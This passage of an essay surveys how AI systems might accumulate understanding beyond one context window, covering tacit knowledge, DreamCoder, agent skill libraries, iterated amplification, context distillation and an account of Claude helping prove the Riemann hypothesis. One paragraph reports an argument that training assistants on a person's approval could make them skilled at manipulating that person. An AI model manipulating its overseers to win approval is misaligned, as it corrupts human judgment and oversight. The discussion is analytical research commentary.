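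Part of the reason was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to cut them very precisely, which it couldn't do. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One researcher had four contradictory theories of how these lasers worked.

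*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a longer delay. Physicists in Moscow had measured how slowly the vibrations of a sapphire crystal die away. For about 20 years nobody in the West could match their results. A team in Glasgow did so in 1999, during a second visit from a member of the Moscow group. The crystal hangs from a thread, and small faults in how it hangs can spoil the measurement. Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass on in person.

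| Kind | Example | What could get it onto paper |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Tricks that researchers keep to themselves or that journals have no room for | Openness and more space |
| Mismatched salience | The Moscow group used a very short thread, and the Glasgow team didn't know to ask about it | Watching each other work |
| Ostensive | How much grease to put on the thread | Perhaps nothing, because learners need a demonstration |
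| Unrecognised | Habits that matter without anyone realising it | A better understanding of the experiment |
| Uncognised | Speaking one's native language grammatically | Researchers disagree about whether anything could |

A lot of this knowledge is eventually written down. A later article on the TEA laser included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. One American laboratory that followed it still began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. Collins's own paper described the short thread and the grease. He also suggested that scientists report how hard an experiment was, for example that the first success took 165 attempts over 17 months and that a new sample now takes about seven attempts, so that a newcomer doesn't give up after ten. Concept libraries could easily include this information.

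The studies of lasers and crystals are only a partial guide to writing a physics textbook, which doesn't require manual skills like greasing a thread. Collins believed that all knowledge has a tacit part, including knowing how to use *x* in algebra. But he offered the laser study as an illustration, and said he didn't know how to observe the same process in theoretical work.

Builders of expert systems had similar trouble with knowledge that involved no manual skill. These programs, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, imitated a specialist by applying if-then rules. The builders got the rules by interviewing specialists, who often described a tidier method than the one they used, or remembered an exception only when the program got a case wrong. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck.

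But a rule that an expert can't state can sometimes still be written down. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. The rules from interviews with a plant pathologist ranked the correct disease first about 72% of the time, while the rules that a program derived from a few hundred diagnosed plants did so more than 97% of the time. This supports Christiano's view that a group could learn some skills from records instead of by questioning the expert.

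### From a repeated pattern to an entry

A group can also build entries from its own work. For example, it could draw on 300 problems its workers have solved, such as finding the largest field that a given length of fence can enclose, or the one-litre tin that uses the least metal.

1. They notice a repeated pattern. Someone who compares the solutions sees that, at the best choice, a tiny change makes almost no difference.
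2. They name it. A "stationary point" is a place where the derivative is zero.
3. They state when it applies. The curve has to be smooth, and the best value must not lie at the end of the allowed range.
4. They test it on new problems, including some that might break it. The curve *y* = *x*³ has a stationary point at zero but no highest or lowest value there, so the entry needs a warning.
5. They index it under words that someone with the problem would use, such as "largest" or "cheapest". The memory-impaired patients who learned computing often failed to think of a command they knew when a question used different words.
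6. They prune the library by merging duplicates, correcting entries that mislead people and removing those that nobody uses.

Short-context reasoners have trouble noticing the pattern because none of them sees all the solutions. They could compare solutions two at a time, but 300 solutions make 44,850 pairs, and the group would still have to recognise a shared pattern when the solutions look different.

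### A program that builds its own concepts

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) automated most of this procedure. The system learns to write short programs from examples of what each program should do. It repeats three stages. First, it tries to solve tasks using the functions in its library. Then it finds fragments that its solutions share and adds the most useful ones to the library. Finally, it combines functions at random to create practice problems and trains a neural network to predict which functions a problem needs.

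DreamCoder keeps a new concept if it reduces the total length of the library and the solved programs, after rewriting the programs to use it. *Direct cognition problem* (2026) gives a formula for a simple version of this rule. If a fragment of *b* symbols occurs *r* times, giving it a name saves

(*r* − 1)(*b* − 1) − 2

symbols. For example, a ten-symbol fragment that occurs five times takes up 50 symbols. With a name, it takes five symbols for the uses and 11 for the definition, which saves 34. If the fragment occurs only once, naming it costs two symbols, however long it is.

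DreamCoder's own calculation uses probabilities instead of counting symbols. The system also finds patterns that are hard to see in the original code. For example, its first programs for doubling every number in a list and for subtracting one from every number look quite different. After searching about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting them, it found that both use the function programmers call "map", which applies an operation to each item in turn.

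From 109 training tasks on lists, DreamCoder built about 20 functions. It learned to pick out the items that meet a condition, used this to find the largest item, and used that to find the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list by finding the largest number, the second largest and so on. DreamCoder found this sorting program, which makes five function calls, in under ten minutes. Written with only the functions it started with, the program would take 32 calls, and a blind search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

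With a ten-minute limit, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another test, it received numerical data that obeyed 60 laws and identities from physics and mathematics, and after eight rounds it had learned 93% of them. It first built operations on vectors, and then a general inverse-square law that it used for both gravity and electrical force.

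Shorter programs make the search easier, but a larger library adds options at every step. With ten functions, there are 10³² possible sequences of 32 calls, while with 30 functions there are about 24 million sequences of five calls. If the neural network can narrow each choice to five likely functions, only 3,125 five-call sequences remain.

On drawing pictures and building towers from blocks, the full DreamCoder system learned to solve nearly all the new tasks. None of the alternatives, which included versions without the network or without new concepts, solved more than 60%. The library therefore held only part of DreamCoder's expertise. The rest was in the network, which was trained to pick which concept to try, much as the chess master starts with good moves.

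Compression also favours concepts that have already been useful many times. Physicists in 1907 would have had no reason to add Riemann's geometry to a library built this way, because they hadn't used it to solve any problems about gravity.

### Playbooks for language models

A language model can keep its library in ordinary language, but it can also destroy the library while updating it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, saw this with an earlier method in which a model rewrites all its accumulated lessons after every task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a test that involves using apps such as email. At step 60, the lessons took up 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without any lessons.

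Their own method, ACE, stores each lesson as a separate entry, with counts of how often it has helped or misled the model. The model attempts a task, works out what went right or wrong, and drafts new entries. An ordinary program adds these to the rest and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole store. ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%. It reached 57.2% even without access to correct answers during learning, because the model still got feedback on whether its code had worked.

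The method depends on this kind of feedback. On a task of labelling terms in financial documents, updating the store without access to the correct answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. If a library's writers can't tell which attempts succeeded, they can add bad advice as easily as good advice.

Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, often do better with long, detailed notes than with concise generalisations. This need not conflict with DreamCoder's use of compression, because the material is different. Lessons about AppWorld include many details of particular apps that no general principle would cover. Zhang and colleagues accept that a single reusable rule may be enough for some puzzles.

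### Libraries that nobody used

Other systems store working programs or proofs instead of advice. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether two of these systems used what they had saved. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, which are small proved results meant for use in larger proofs. In the records of its successful attempts, only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE, which saves Python functions, was tested on 3,201 questions and reused a saved function in only three correct answers. When the researchers stopped TroVE from using its library, it did better in three of the four subjects they tested.

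In the original papers, both systems scored higher than their competitors. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues attributed the higher scores mainly to repeated attempts and error correction. They cautioned that the test questions may have had too little in common for any library to help.

Newer models didn't change the result for LEGO-Prover. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), the same researchers found no lemma that the system had reused word for word. Given the same number of attempts, the stronger models solved more problems with LEGO-Prover than with a simpler system without a library. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 to 14 times as much, and at equal cost the advantage disappeared.

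By 2026, agents were reusing their libraries heavily on some kinds of task. *SkillAny* (2026) reports that a web agent used learned skills in 31% to 56% of its steps, depending on the website. In *LAGO* (2026), systems took about 79% to 86% of their specialised helper agents from a library instead of creating new ones. *LAGO* notes that its figures measure how often systems retrieve from the library, not whether retrieval helps.

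*SEAR* (2026) gives better evidence of a benefit, from agents that write programs to control robots. One model, Kimi-k3, did 26 percentage points worse with its library during the first seven steps of learning, but 24 to 35 points better from step 28 onwards. Agents in separate runs also developed the same concepts under different names, which suggests that the concepts reflected something about the tasks. But the agents didn't use most of what was in their libraries, and the most popular tenth of the skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses.

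The 2024 finding therefore no longer holds in general, though it may still apply when tasks have little in common. Much also depends on the model. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex kept a fairly small library and used it often, while the older GPT-4o collected more skills and used them less.

A larger library isn't necessarily better. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) found that the size of an agent's library did not explain how well it coped when websites changed. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) tested 38 combinations of task and model in which every skill written for the task had helped. When the researchers expanded these sets to 202 skills, the success rate fell by 21 percentage points. They chose these cases for the experiment, so the result may not be typical, but it suggests that good entries can do harm when there are too many to choose from.

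### Learning to ask better questions

Rohin Shah summarised Harth's main doubt about HCH as being that good ways to split problems are hard to find. As people learn, they get better at this and improve the concepts they think with, but a tree of newcomers may do neither. Harth gave his own essays as an example. Two early drafts answered the wrong questions, and he said he wouldn't have realised this without writing them.

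Shah agreed with most of the reasoning but was not convinced by the conclusion. Amplification is meant to approximate a tree of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ people, or about 10³⁰. If each round of training added one level to the tree, roughly doubling its size, about 99 rounds would be enough, although imperfect training might require a hundred times as many. Shah expected the work of a group that large to look more like brute-force search than like one person's reasoning. Harth had excluded brute force from his argument, so their disagreement is partly about which methods to count.

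A concept library offers another answer, because it can store facts and also ways of splitting problems. Harth's worker at the top of the tree has an hour and starts with no experience of the problem. An entry could list the questions that helped with similar problems and those that looked promising but led nowhere. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) takes this further by letting a system revise its method of building and organising notes, so ACE's procedure is only one of many the system could use.

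These methods work best when there are solved problems to learn from. DreamCoder could progress from simple list tasks to sorting because researchers gave it tasks of varying difficulty and examples for checking each answer. A group working on gravity in 1907 could have checked a theory against the orbits of the planets, but it would have had few easier problems that pointed towards curved spacetime.

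The group would have to invent those problems itself. DreamCoder makes up random problems for practice, but it doesn't choose them as steps towards a harder goal. Ellis and colleagues considered adding this ability an important next step. Einstein chose such a problem when he asked how gravity would look to a rotating observer, a simpler question that seems to have led him to the metric.

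## Training accumulated understanding into the next model

DreamCoder kept part of its expertise in a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Christiano's scheme stores most of its long-term memory in weights. After each round of distillation, copies of the trained model form the next group. They don't need to read the earlier group's notes, because training has already changed how they answer.

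### The arithmetic of repeated rounds

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes this procedure as a recursion. If *H* is a person and *A*₀ is a simple assistant, then

*A*ₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(*H*, *A*ₙ)).

In each round the person works with copies of the current assistant, and training turns that team into the next assistant.

Suppose the person asks ten sub-questions for every answer, and the first assistant can do only what one person does in one session. The first trained model then imitates a tree of 11 sessions, one by the person and ten by assistants. The second imitates a tree of 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 sessions, and the sixth a tree of 1,111,111. Running that last tree directly would take over a million sessions for each answer. If developers train each model on 10,000 answers, all six rounds take 660,000 sessions, and the last model can then answer any number of questions with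 one call each.

Training can also introduce errors. If each round keeps 95% of the quality, six rounds keep 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Over the 99 rounds in Shah's estimate, less than 1% would be left.

Whether the sixth model beats the first assistant depends on how much each round of teamwork helps. If a group does 10% better than one of its members, each round multiplies quality by 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, and six rounds improve it by about 30%. If the group does only 4% better, quality falls each round. The calculation is only illustrative and, like Harth's model, represents understanding as a single number.

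### Five puzzles from 2018

The five puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used, with a program in place of the person, show how the rounds build on one another.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where is item *x* after *k* shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Ask for the values of the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
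| Wildcards | What is the total value of all strings that match a pattern such as 0??1??, where ? is 0 or 1? | Replace the first ? with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How many one-way links lead from *x* to *y*? | Ask for the first stop, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Linked groups | Which label belongs to the group of points containing *x*? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

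In the permutation puzzle, splitting the question saves no work by itself, but training makes it useful. Without training, finding an item's place after 40 shuffles takes 40 look-ups whether workers keep halving the problem or follow the item one shuffle at a time.

1. The model starts by answering at random. The program can work out two or three shuffles with look-ups alone, and the model learns to copy those answers.
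2. The program can now ask the model for help with four to seven shuffles. For five, it asks about two shuffles, then two more, and looks up the last one.
3. The model learns these answers too. The same process extends its range to 15 shuffles, then 31, then 63.

After these five stages, the model can answer the question about 40 shuffles in one call. In practice the stages overlapped, because the team kept producing answers while the model was still learning from earlier ones. A second model learned to imitate how the program split questions, which is why the program had to do so little.

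On all five puzzles, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Some accuracy was lost at each level, but the losses were small in these experiments. The team needs several correct answers from the model to produce one of its own, so if the model is right 99% of the time and the team needs two answers, the team will be right about 98% of the time. The model then copies the team slightly imperfectly, which loses a little more.

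In the shortest-path puzzle, the program asks the model for the first stop on the way from *x* to *y*. It then gets a second suggestion, which may be a random neighbour of *x*, and keeps the better one. Workers who followed this rule without training could pass the same question down the tree forever. Training gradually improves the model's random guesses because the program can compare two suggestions.

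The training questions also had to include every kind of sub-question the program might generate. This was easy for puzzles with known solutions, but a group developing a new science would have to choose its training questions before it knew which sub-questions would matter.

### What Go provides that open questions don't

AlphaGo Zero also improved by learning to imitate a slower version of itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe in *AlphaGo Zero* how the program started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its network learned to predict the move a search would choose and the eventual winner. According to Christiano's 2017 essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, each search took 1,600 steps.

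The comparison is weaker for the prediction of the winner. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagined a different Go program, a network whose choice of move improves somewhat the longer it runs. Developers could train a second network to produce directly the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second network for longer, and repeat. This would reach the network's final choice of move sooner. But if that choice is mediocre, the procedure wouldn't reveal it, because no step checks who wins.

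A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that somebody wins a game of Go even when both players play badly, so AlphaGo Zero always has something to learn from. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explains that AlphaGo Zero's method strengthens an existing training signal, while amplification builds one from scratch.

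The experiments settle only part of this. The model never saw the correct final answers, but the program's look-ups always returned correct facts, which kept the model's answers tied to the puzzle. A group working on gravity has no way to look up whether a rotating observer is a good thing to think about, though it can check its predicted orbits.

If a person's approval is the only check, training can reward the wrong ability. Suppose the person asks several assistants for a plan and accepts the first one they like. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* argues that training on these choices favours assistants that quickly produce acceptable plans, and that after a few more rounds the assistants could become very good at manipulating the person.

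### A worker who starts the day trained

Distillation is a strong answer to the part of the objection about what a worker knows. An author who works for only one day can't learn a chess master's patterns in that time, but a trained copy could start the day knowing all of them. It would also avoid the limit on the alchemists' guild, because it wouldn't have to reread everything. At Einstein's lectures, a well-trained copy would be more like Hilbert than like a newcomer with perfect notes.

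Training also changes Harth's argument about primitives, the hidden computations that a tree of people can use but not divide. A calculation that took one group thousands of steps can become a primitive for the next group. The model may then be unable to explain where an answer came from, as Ramanujan was.

Training doesn't remove the limit on new work. Until someone trains the model again, a copy that makes progress on Tuesday still has to leave notes for Wednesday's copy. If the partial results form a wide state that nobody can summarise, those notes will be poor, and the later training will have to rely on them.

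A model that perfectly predicts the group's answers comes closer to HCH with each round but never passes it. It still cannot learn the random function in Christiano's example, which is hidden in someone's brain, because the group never produces the missing values.

The first group also has to produce something worth learning. Yudkowsky's doubts about one-day workers apply here, and the experiments with people give them some support. Ought's reading groups and the ten-minute programmers both struggled with problems that one person could probably have solved alone. If a group is worse than its members, training on its answers makes the next group worse too.

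Language models are a more promising starting point because they can already do far more than arithmetic. Recursive calls greatly improved GPT-5's answers about pairs of list entries, so training a member on the group's answers could help with that task. But without hints, recursive calls made GPT-5.2 much worse at mathematics. Developers would therefore need to check that the group does better than one member before training on the group's answers.

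### From notes to weights

In context distillation, a teacher model receives a question and some notes, while a student model receives only the question. Training adjusts the student until it answers as if it had the notes too. The two can start as copies of the same model.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write its own answers during training, so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. At each token, training reduces the quantity

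Σ *p*(*w*) log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)),

where *p*(*w*) is the probability that the student gives to each possible next token *w*, and *q*(*w*) is the teacher's probability. If the student is undecided between "add" and "multiply", and the notes make the teacher 90% sure of "multiply", the sum is about 0.51. It falls to zero when the student is equally sure without the notes.

In their main experiment, a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, attempted mathematics problems and wrote notes on the general lessons from its attempts, without seeing the correct answers. One lesson was that remainders often repeat in a cycle, and that knowing the cycle's length can save a lot of calculation, which is how four short steps can replace a million squarings.

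The model solved 75.0% of the test problems without the lessons, 77.6% with the lessons in its prompt, and 79.7% after training on them. Part of the last gain may come from the extra problems used in training. Ye and colleagues also kept whichever version of the model scored best on the test, which slightly inflates the result. Even so, this is a small example of a model using ungraded attempts to produce something worth distilling.

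The lessons mattered more than the record of the attempts. In another comparison, putting the raw attempts in the prompt lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%. Smaller models could also do worse when given the larger model's lessons directly, but they improved when they learned the lessons through distillation.

Keeping the teacher fixed also helped. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a student with a fixed teacher reached 53.9%, while one whose teacher changed along with it reached 18.8%. This favours separate rounds of work and training, but Ye and colleagues left the gradual accumulation of experience over many rounds to future research. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (October 2026) extends the technique to image generators, with the aim of making a short request work as well as the detailed prompt an agent would have written.

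A model that has fully absorbed its notes should do equally well with or without them. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested this in 14 setups. In some, the notes still helped, which suggests the model had absorbed only part of them. In others, giving the notes back lowered accuracy and turned correct answers into wrong ones. So a group that trains its workers on a concept library can't assume that also giving them the library while they work will help.

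### A memory for a book too long to read

A group can also train a memory that stays separate from the model. When a transformer reads a text, it stores numbers for every token to refer back to, and for a long text these take up a lot of computer memory. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trained a much smaller set of such numbers for each document and left the model's weights unchanged. On average, the model performed as well with these "cartridges" as with the full text, while using 38.6 times less memory.

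A cartridge trained to reproduce a document could memorise it almost perfectly but did badly on other kinds of question, like the memory-impaired patients who could answer only in the words of their lessons. So Eyuboglu and colleagues had the model ask and answer its own questions about short passages, and trained the cartridge on these conversations. They included requests for summaries, uses and creative work as well as facts.

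One of the documents was a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers. The model had a context window of 128,000 tokens, and each conversation drew on a passage of at most about 4,000 tokens. With the finished cartridge, the model translated Kalamang as well as it did with a 60,000-token selection that people had prepared for the task.

This is one of the best examples of short readings combining to work like a long one. But the textbook already explained its subject, and translation doesn't require finding a new concept. The model can also use several cartridges together without further training. It could answer questions that needed two companies' annual reports by using a separate cartridge for each.

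Making a cartridge took about 30 minutes on a machine with eight H100 chips. A three-year apprenticeship of 44 million tokens would fill about 91 documents the size of the Kalamang textbook. At 30 minutes each, making their cartridges would take about 46 hours on that machine. Eyuboglu and colleagues combined only two cartridges at a time, so their results don't show whether a model could use 91 at once.

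### Models that write their own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write better material for its own training. The model reads a short passage and writes down what follows from it. The researchers fine-tune (further train) a copy of the model on this text, then ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. They then train the original model to write more like the texts that led to the best scores.

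| What the model trained on | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own statements | 39.7% |
| The passage and statements by the stronger GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Its own statements, after learning to write them | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone achieved almost nothing, so how someone writes up a result can matter as much as whether they record it. The model needed people's help to learn to write the statements, though. Each passage came with questions and correct answers, and *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that people also designed the template.

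Testing one set of statements took 30 to 45 seconds, because it required training and examining a new copy of the model. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five attempts at each passage, make 500 tests, which would take roughly four to six hours if run one after another.

When the model learned a series of passages, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training on new material changes weights that the model relied on for the old material. *STABLE* (2025) proposes testing each update for damage before accepting it.

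### Learning without forgetting

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reduced forgetting by using a teacher that stays close to the student. The teacher is the same model with a worked example in its context, and the student learns to answer the same way without the example. Because the teacher explains the answer in the model's own style, the weights don't have to change as much.

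Shenfeld and colleagues used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% when it had the right article in its context. It had learned more than a set of fixed replies, since it also scored 98% on indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid in 2025, compared with 80% after fine-tuning.

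In another test, a model learned to answer chemistry questions, use software tools and reason about medicine, one after another. It kept each skill while learning the next, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damaged the earlier ones. Three skills are far less than a model would have to retain from years of research, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that some loss of older abilities remains. Forgetting was still a practical problem in October 2026, according to *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

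The method used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took about four times as long. It depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. A model with 3 billion parameters that taught itself this way did worse than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, but the method was ahead by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion.

Teacher models can also pass on bad habits. Some student models began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had no text. This was easy to notice and fairly easy to suppress, but a mistaken assumption about physics could spread to every copy in the same way. The method also had trouble teaching a model to reason step by step if it didn't already do so. Facts and skills seem easier to add than a new way of thinking, which critics of short contexts care about most.

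### Knowledge that nobody can read

If a group finds out that the hole argument is wrong, it can cross out the page in its notes and look for other pages that cite that page. Once the argument has influenced a model's weights, developers have no separate entry to delete. They can train the model on a correction, but they can't easily see what else depended on the mistake. A cartridge is easier to remove, but it also stores its contents as numbers rather than readable text.

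Training also discards the steps that led to an answer. Christiano and colleagues expected the trained model to use a different procedure from the tree of sub-questions that produced its training data. They saw this as an advantage because considering a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But a supervisor who approved every step of the tree still has to find out what the model learned from it.

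Imitative generalization, a proposal by Christiano that the alignment researcher Beth Barnes later explained in more detail, tries to keep the knowledge readable. Take the doctor who has learned to spot tumours from twenty years of X-rays. A developer could train a model on the same X-rays and the patients' later diagnoses, but would not know what the model was looking for. Under imitative generalization, the developer instead searches for a written guide that helps people make the same predictions. The search looks for the guide with the highest value of

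log *P*(guide) + Σ log *P*(diagnosis | X-ray, guide).

The first term measures how plausible people find the guide before they see the records. The second measures how well they predict each diagnosis using the guide. A model then learns to predict what people with the best guide would say about new X-rays.

Suppose most of the patients with tumours went to one hospital, which stamps a mark in the corner of its X-rays. An ordinary model might learn to look for the mark, and would fail at other hospitals. A guide that relied on the same shortcut would have to list the mark as a sign of cancer, which people would find implausible.

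For a difficult subject, the guide could be far too long for one person to read. People would have to consult it through trees of questions and pointers, and models would have to help write it and predict how people would use it. The guide is also limited to what someone can put into words, so if the best predictions rely on tacit knowledge, people who use the guide will do worse than a model trained directly on the X-rays.

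## What AI systems have done on research longer than one context window

The demonstrations that Christiano forecast in 2018 were slow to arrive, but by the end of 2026 AI agents had produced research far too long for any one of them to hold in context. The largest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. Unlike Christiano's one-day authors, these agents had read most of mathematics in training and could store results in a formal library, and some had an expert to guide them. Any of these differences could explain their success.

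### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers *s*. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all of these other points have real part ½. Their positions determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from its average.

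In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the journalist Kai Williams (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on why people prize the problem. Tao was fairly sure a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. The Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a proof that relies on repeated zeros.

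1. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, even if repeated zeros count more than once. For example, (*x* − 3)² has degree 2, and its only zero counts twice.
2. To limit the number of points *N* on a curve, Stepanov built a function of limited degree that vanishes *m* times at every one of them.
3. The zeros then count for at least *mN*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. With a degree of 1,000, single zeros give a limit of 1,000 points, and zeros repeated 20 times give a limit of 50.

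Mathematicians usually identify a repeated zero by checking that the function's derivative is also zero there. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so this method had no counterpart for the original hypothesis.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces the start of the work to a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Alpöge recognised one of OpenAI's arguments as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He and Claude combined two ideas in a simplified setting, and he then steered them towards a similar situation for whole numbers. They decided to try chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate one more repetition of a zero. Claude suggested that for a sum of length *X* the chain should have about √*X* lifts, or a thousand for a sum of length one million.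 Alpöge wrote that this line alone would "make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs", and that Claude amazed him like this dozens of times.

Claude later searched for the main steps and put together a rough timeline, reproduced in Chinese in *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026). Eleven of its 20 entries date from 6 to 20 October, none from the next 25 days, and nine from 15 and 16 November. Those nine include the chain of √*X* lifts. One records a calculation of what each lift requires, which showed that the argument would stop at 2/3. Others describe ways to get past that point. Some dates mark only when a line of work began, so the gap may not be a real pause. But the cluster at the end fits Alpöge's recollection that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish.

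Alpöge had worked on other problems in the same way. According to 听雨, he would choose a direction, set a batch of Claude agents to work on it, and show promising results to a few outside experts. The agents sometimes produced thousands of pages of calculation that even specialists struggled to read, so he used another language model to translate them into ordinary mathematics. His account of the Riemann proof covers the ideas but omits how many agents or sessions took part and what notes the agents left one another.

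### What Alpöge contributed and what Claude contributed

Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, when he tried to learn every tool that might help with it. In 2014, aged 22, he told a Turkish television channel that he dreamed of solving it. So the project had at its centre a person who had been accumulating concepts for more than ten years. He noticed Stepanov's method in OpenAI's argument without being asked to look for it, which is the kind of connection Vaniver thought a tree of questions would miss.

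But Alpöge didn't understand the whole proof either. He has little mastery of the area of number theory that the longer chains of lifts belong to, and Claude supplied the technical knowledge there. He released only computer code, partly because he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Claude's training therefore substituted for years of study that Alpöge had not done, while he judged where Claude should apply its knowledge.

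In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have done this alone and needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. The guidance is well documented, but it is harder to say whether it was necessary, because nobody has reported running the same agents for the same six weeks without him. Some people online took the opposite view, that Claude proved the hypothesis and Alpöge only started the process. That view describes the last two days of the work more accurately than it describes October.

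The case is strong evidence that a long discovery can be made across many contexts when one person remembers why the work is heading where it is, but much weaker evidence that notes alone could have replaced that person.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A Lean library suits workers with short contexts because an agent can cite an earlier theorem by name and rely on its statement without reading its proof. In Ought's terms the name is a pointer, but Lean also guarantees that the theorem has been proved, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The programmers who took ten-minute turns had no such checker to catch their faulty line.

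*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that the library builds directly on only one other, Mathlib, a large shared collection of formal mathematics. Sutherland's checks from the day of the release, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), cover 8,322 Mathlib files. Alpöge's proof has 175,187 files, about 21 times as many.

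Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a much shorter version. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it proves the same five theorems and comes in a compact edition and a more readable one. The table assumes ten tokens per line and a reading speed of 40,000 tokens a day.

| Version | Lines | Tokens | Working days to read |
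|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 17 million | 170 million | 4,250 |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 300,000 | 3 million | 75 |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 76,000 | 760,000 | 19 |

On these assumptions, the original would fill 170 context windows of a million tokens each and would take a person 17 years to read. The compact edition would fit in one window. Its 794 files average just under 100 lines each, the same as in the original, so it is shorter because it has far fewer files.

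Like the length of Einstein's search, the size of the first version was therefore a poor guide to how much anyone has to know to follow the argument. But Sernau's group started shortening the proof only after it was finished, and they could run the checker on anything they rewrote. In October there was no proof to shorten, and a group could not have known which of its results the final argument would use.

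A short formal proof can also be hard to learn from. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, and writing an explanation for people is a different kind of work. Rubinstein, a number theorist, began writing one with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The working draft was 164 pages long on 21 November and 265 pages a day later, by which time the formal proof was complete. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 simpler statements, none of which it fully proves.

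Alpöge had Claude write the argument out in prose as a joke. The result was more than 250,000 pages long, and its first theorem was that any number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½.

People also write long proofs without AI assistance. For example, Alessandro Maria Masullo has a separate 940-page draft proof, though Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready.

### Agents whose guide was not a mathematician

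An earlier result is closer to a test of what Claude could do without an expert. In August 2026, an unreleased research version of Claude improved a lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that have real part ½. Anthropic describes how the model did this.

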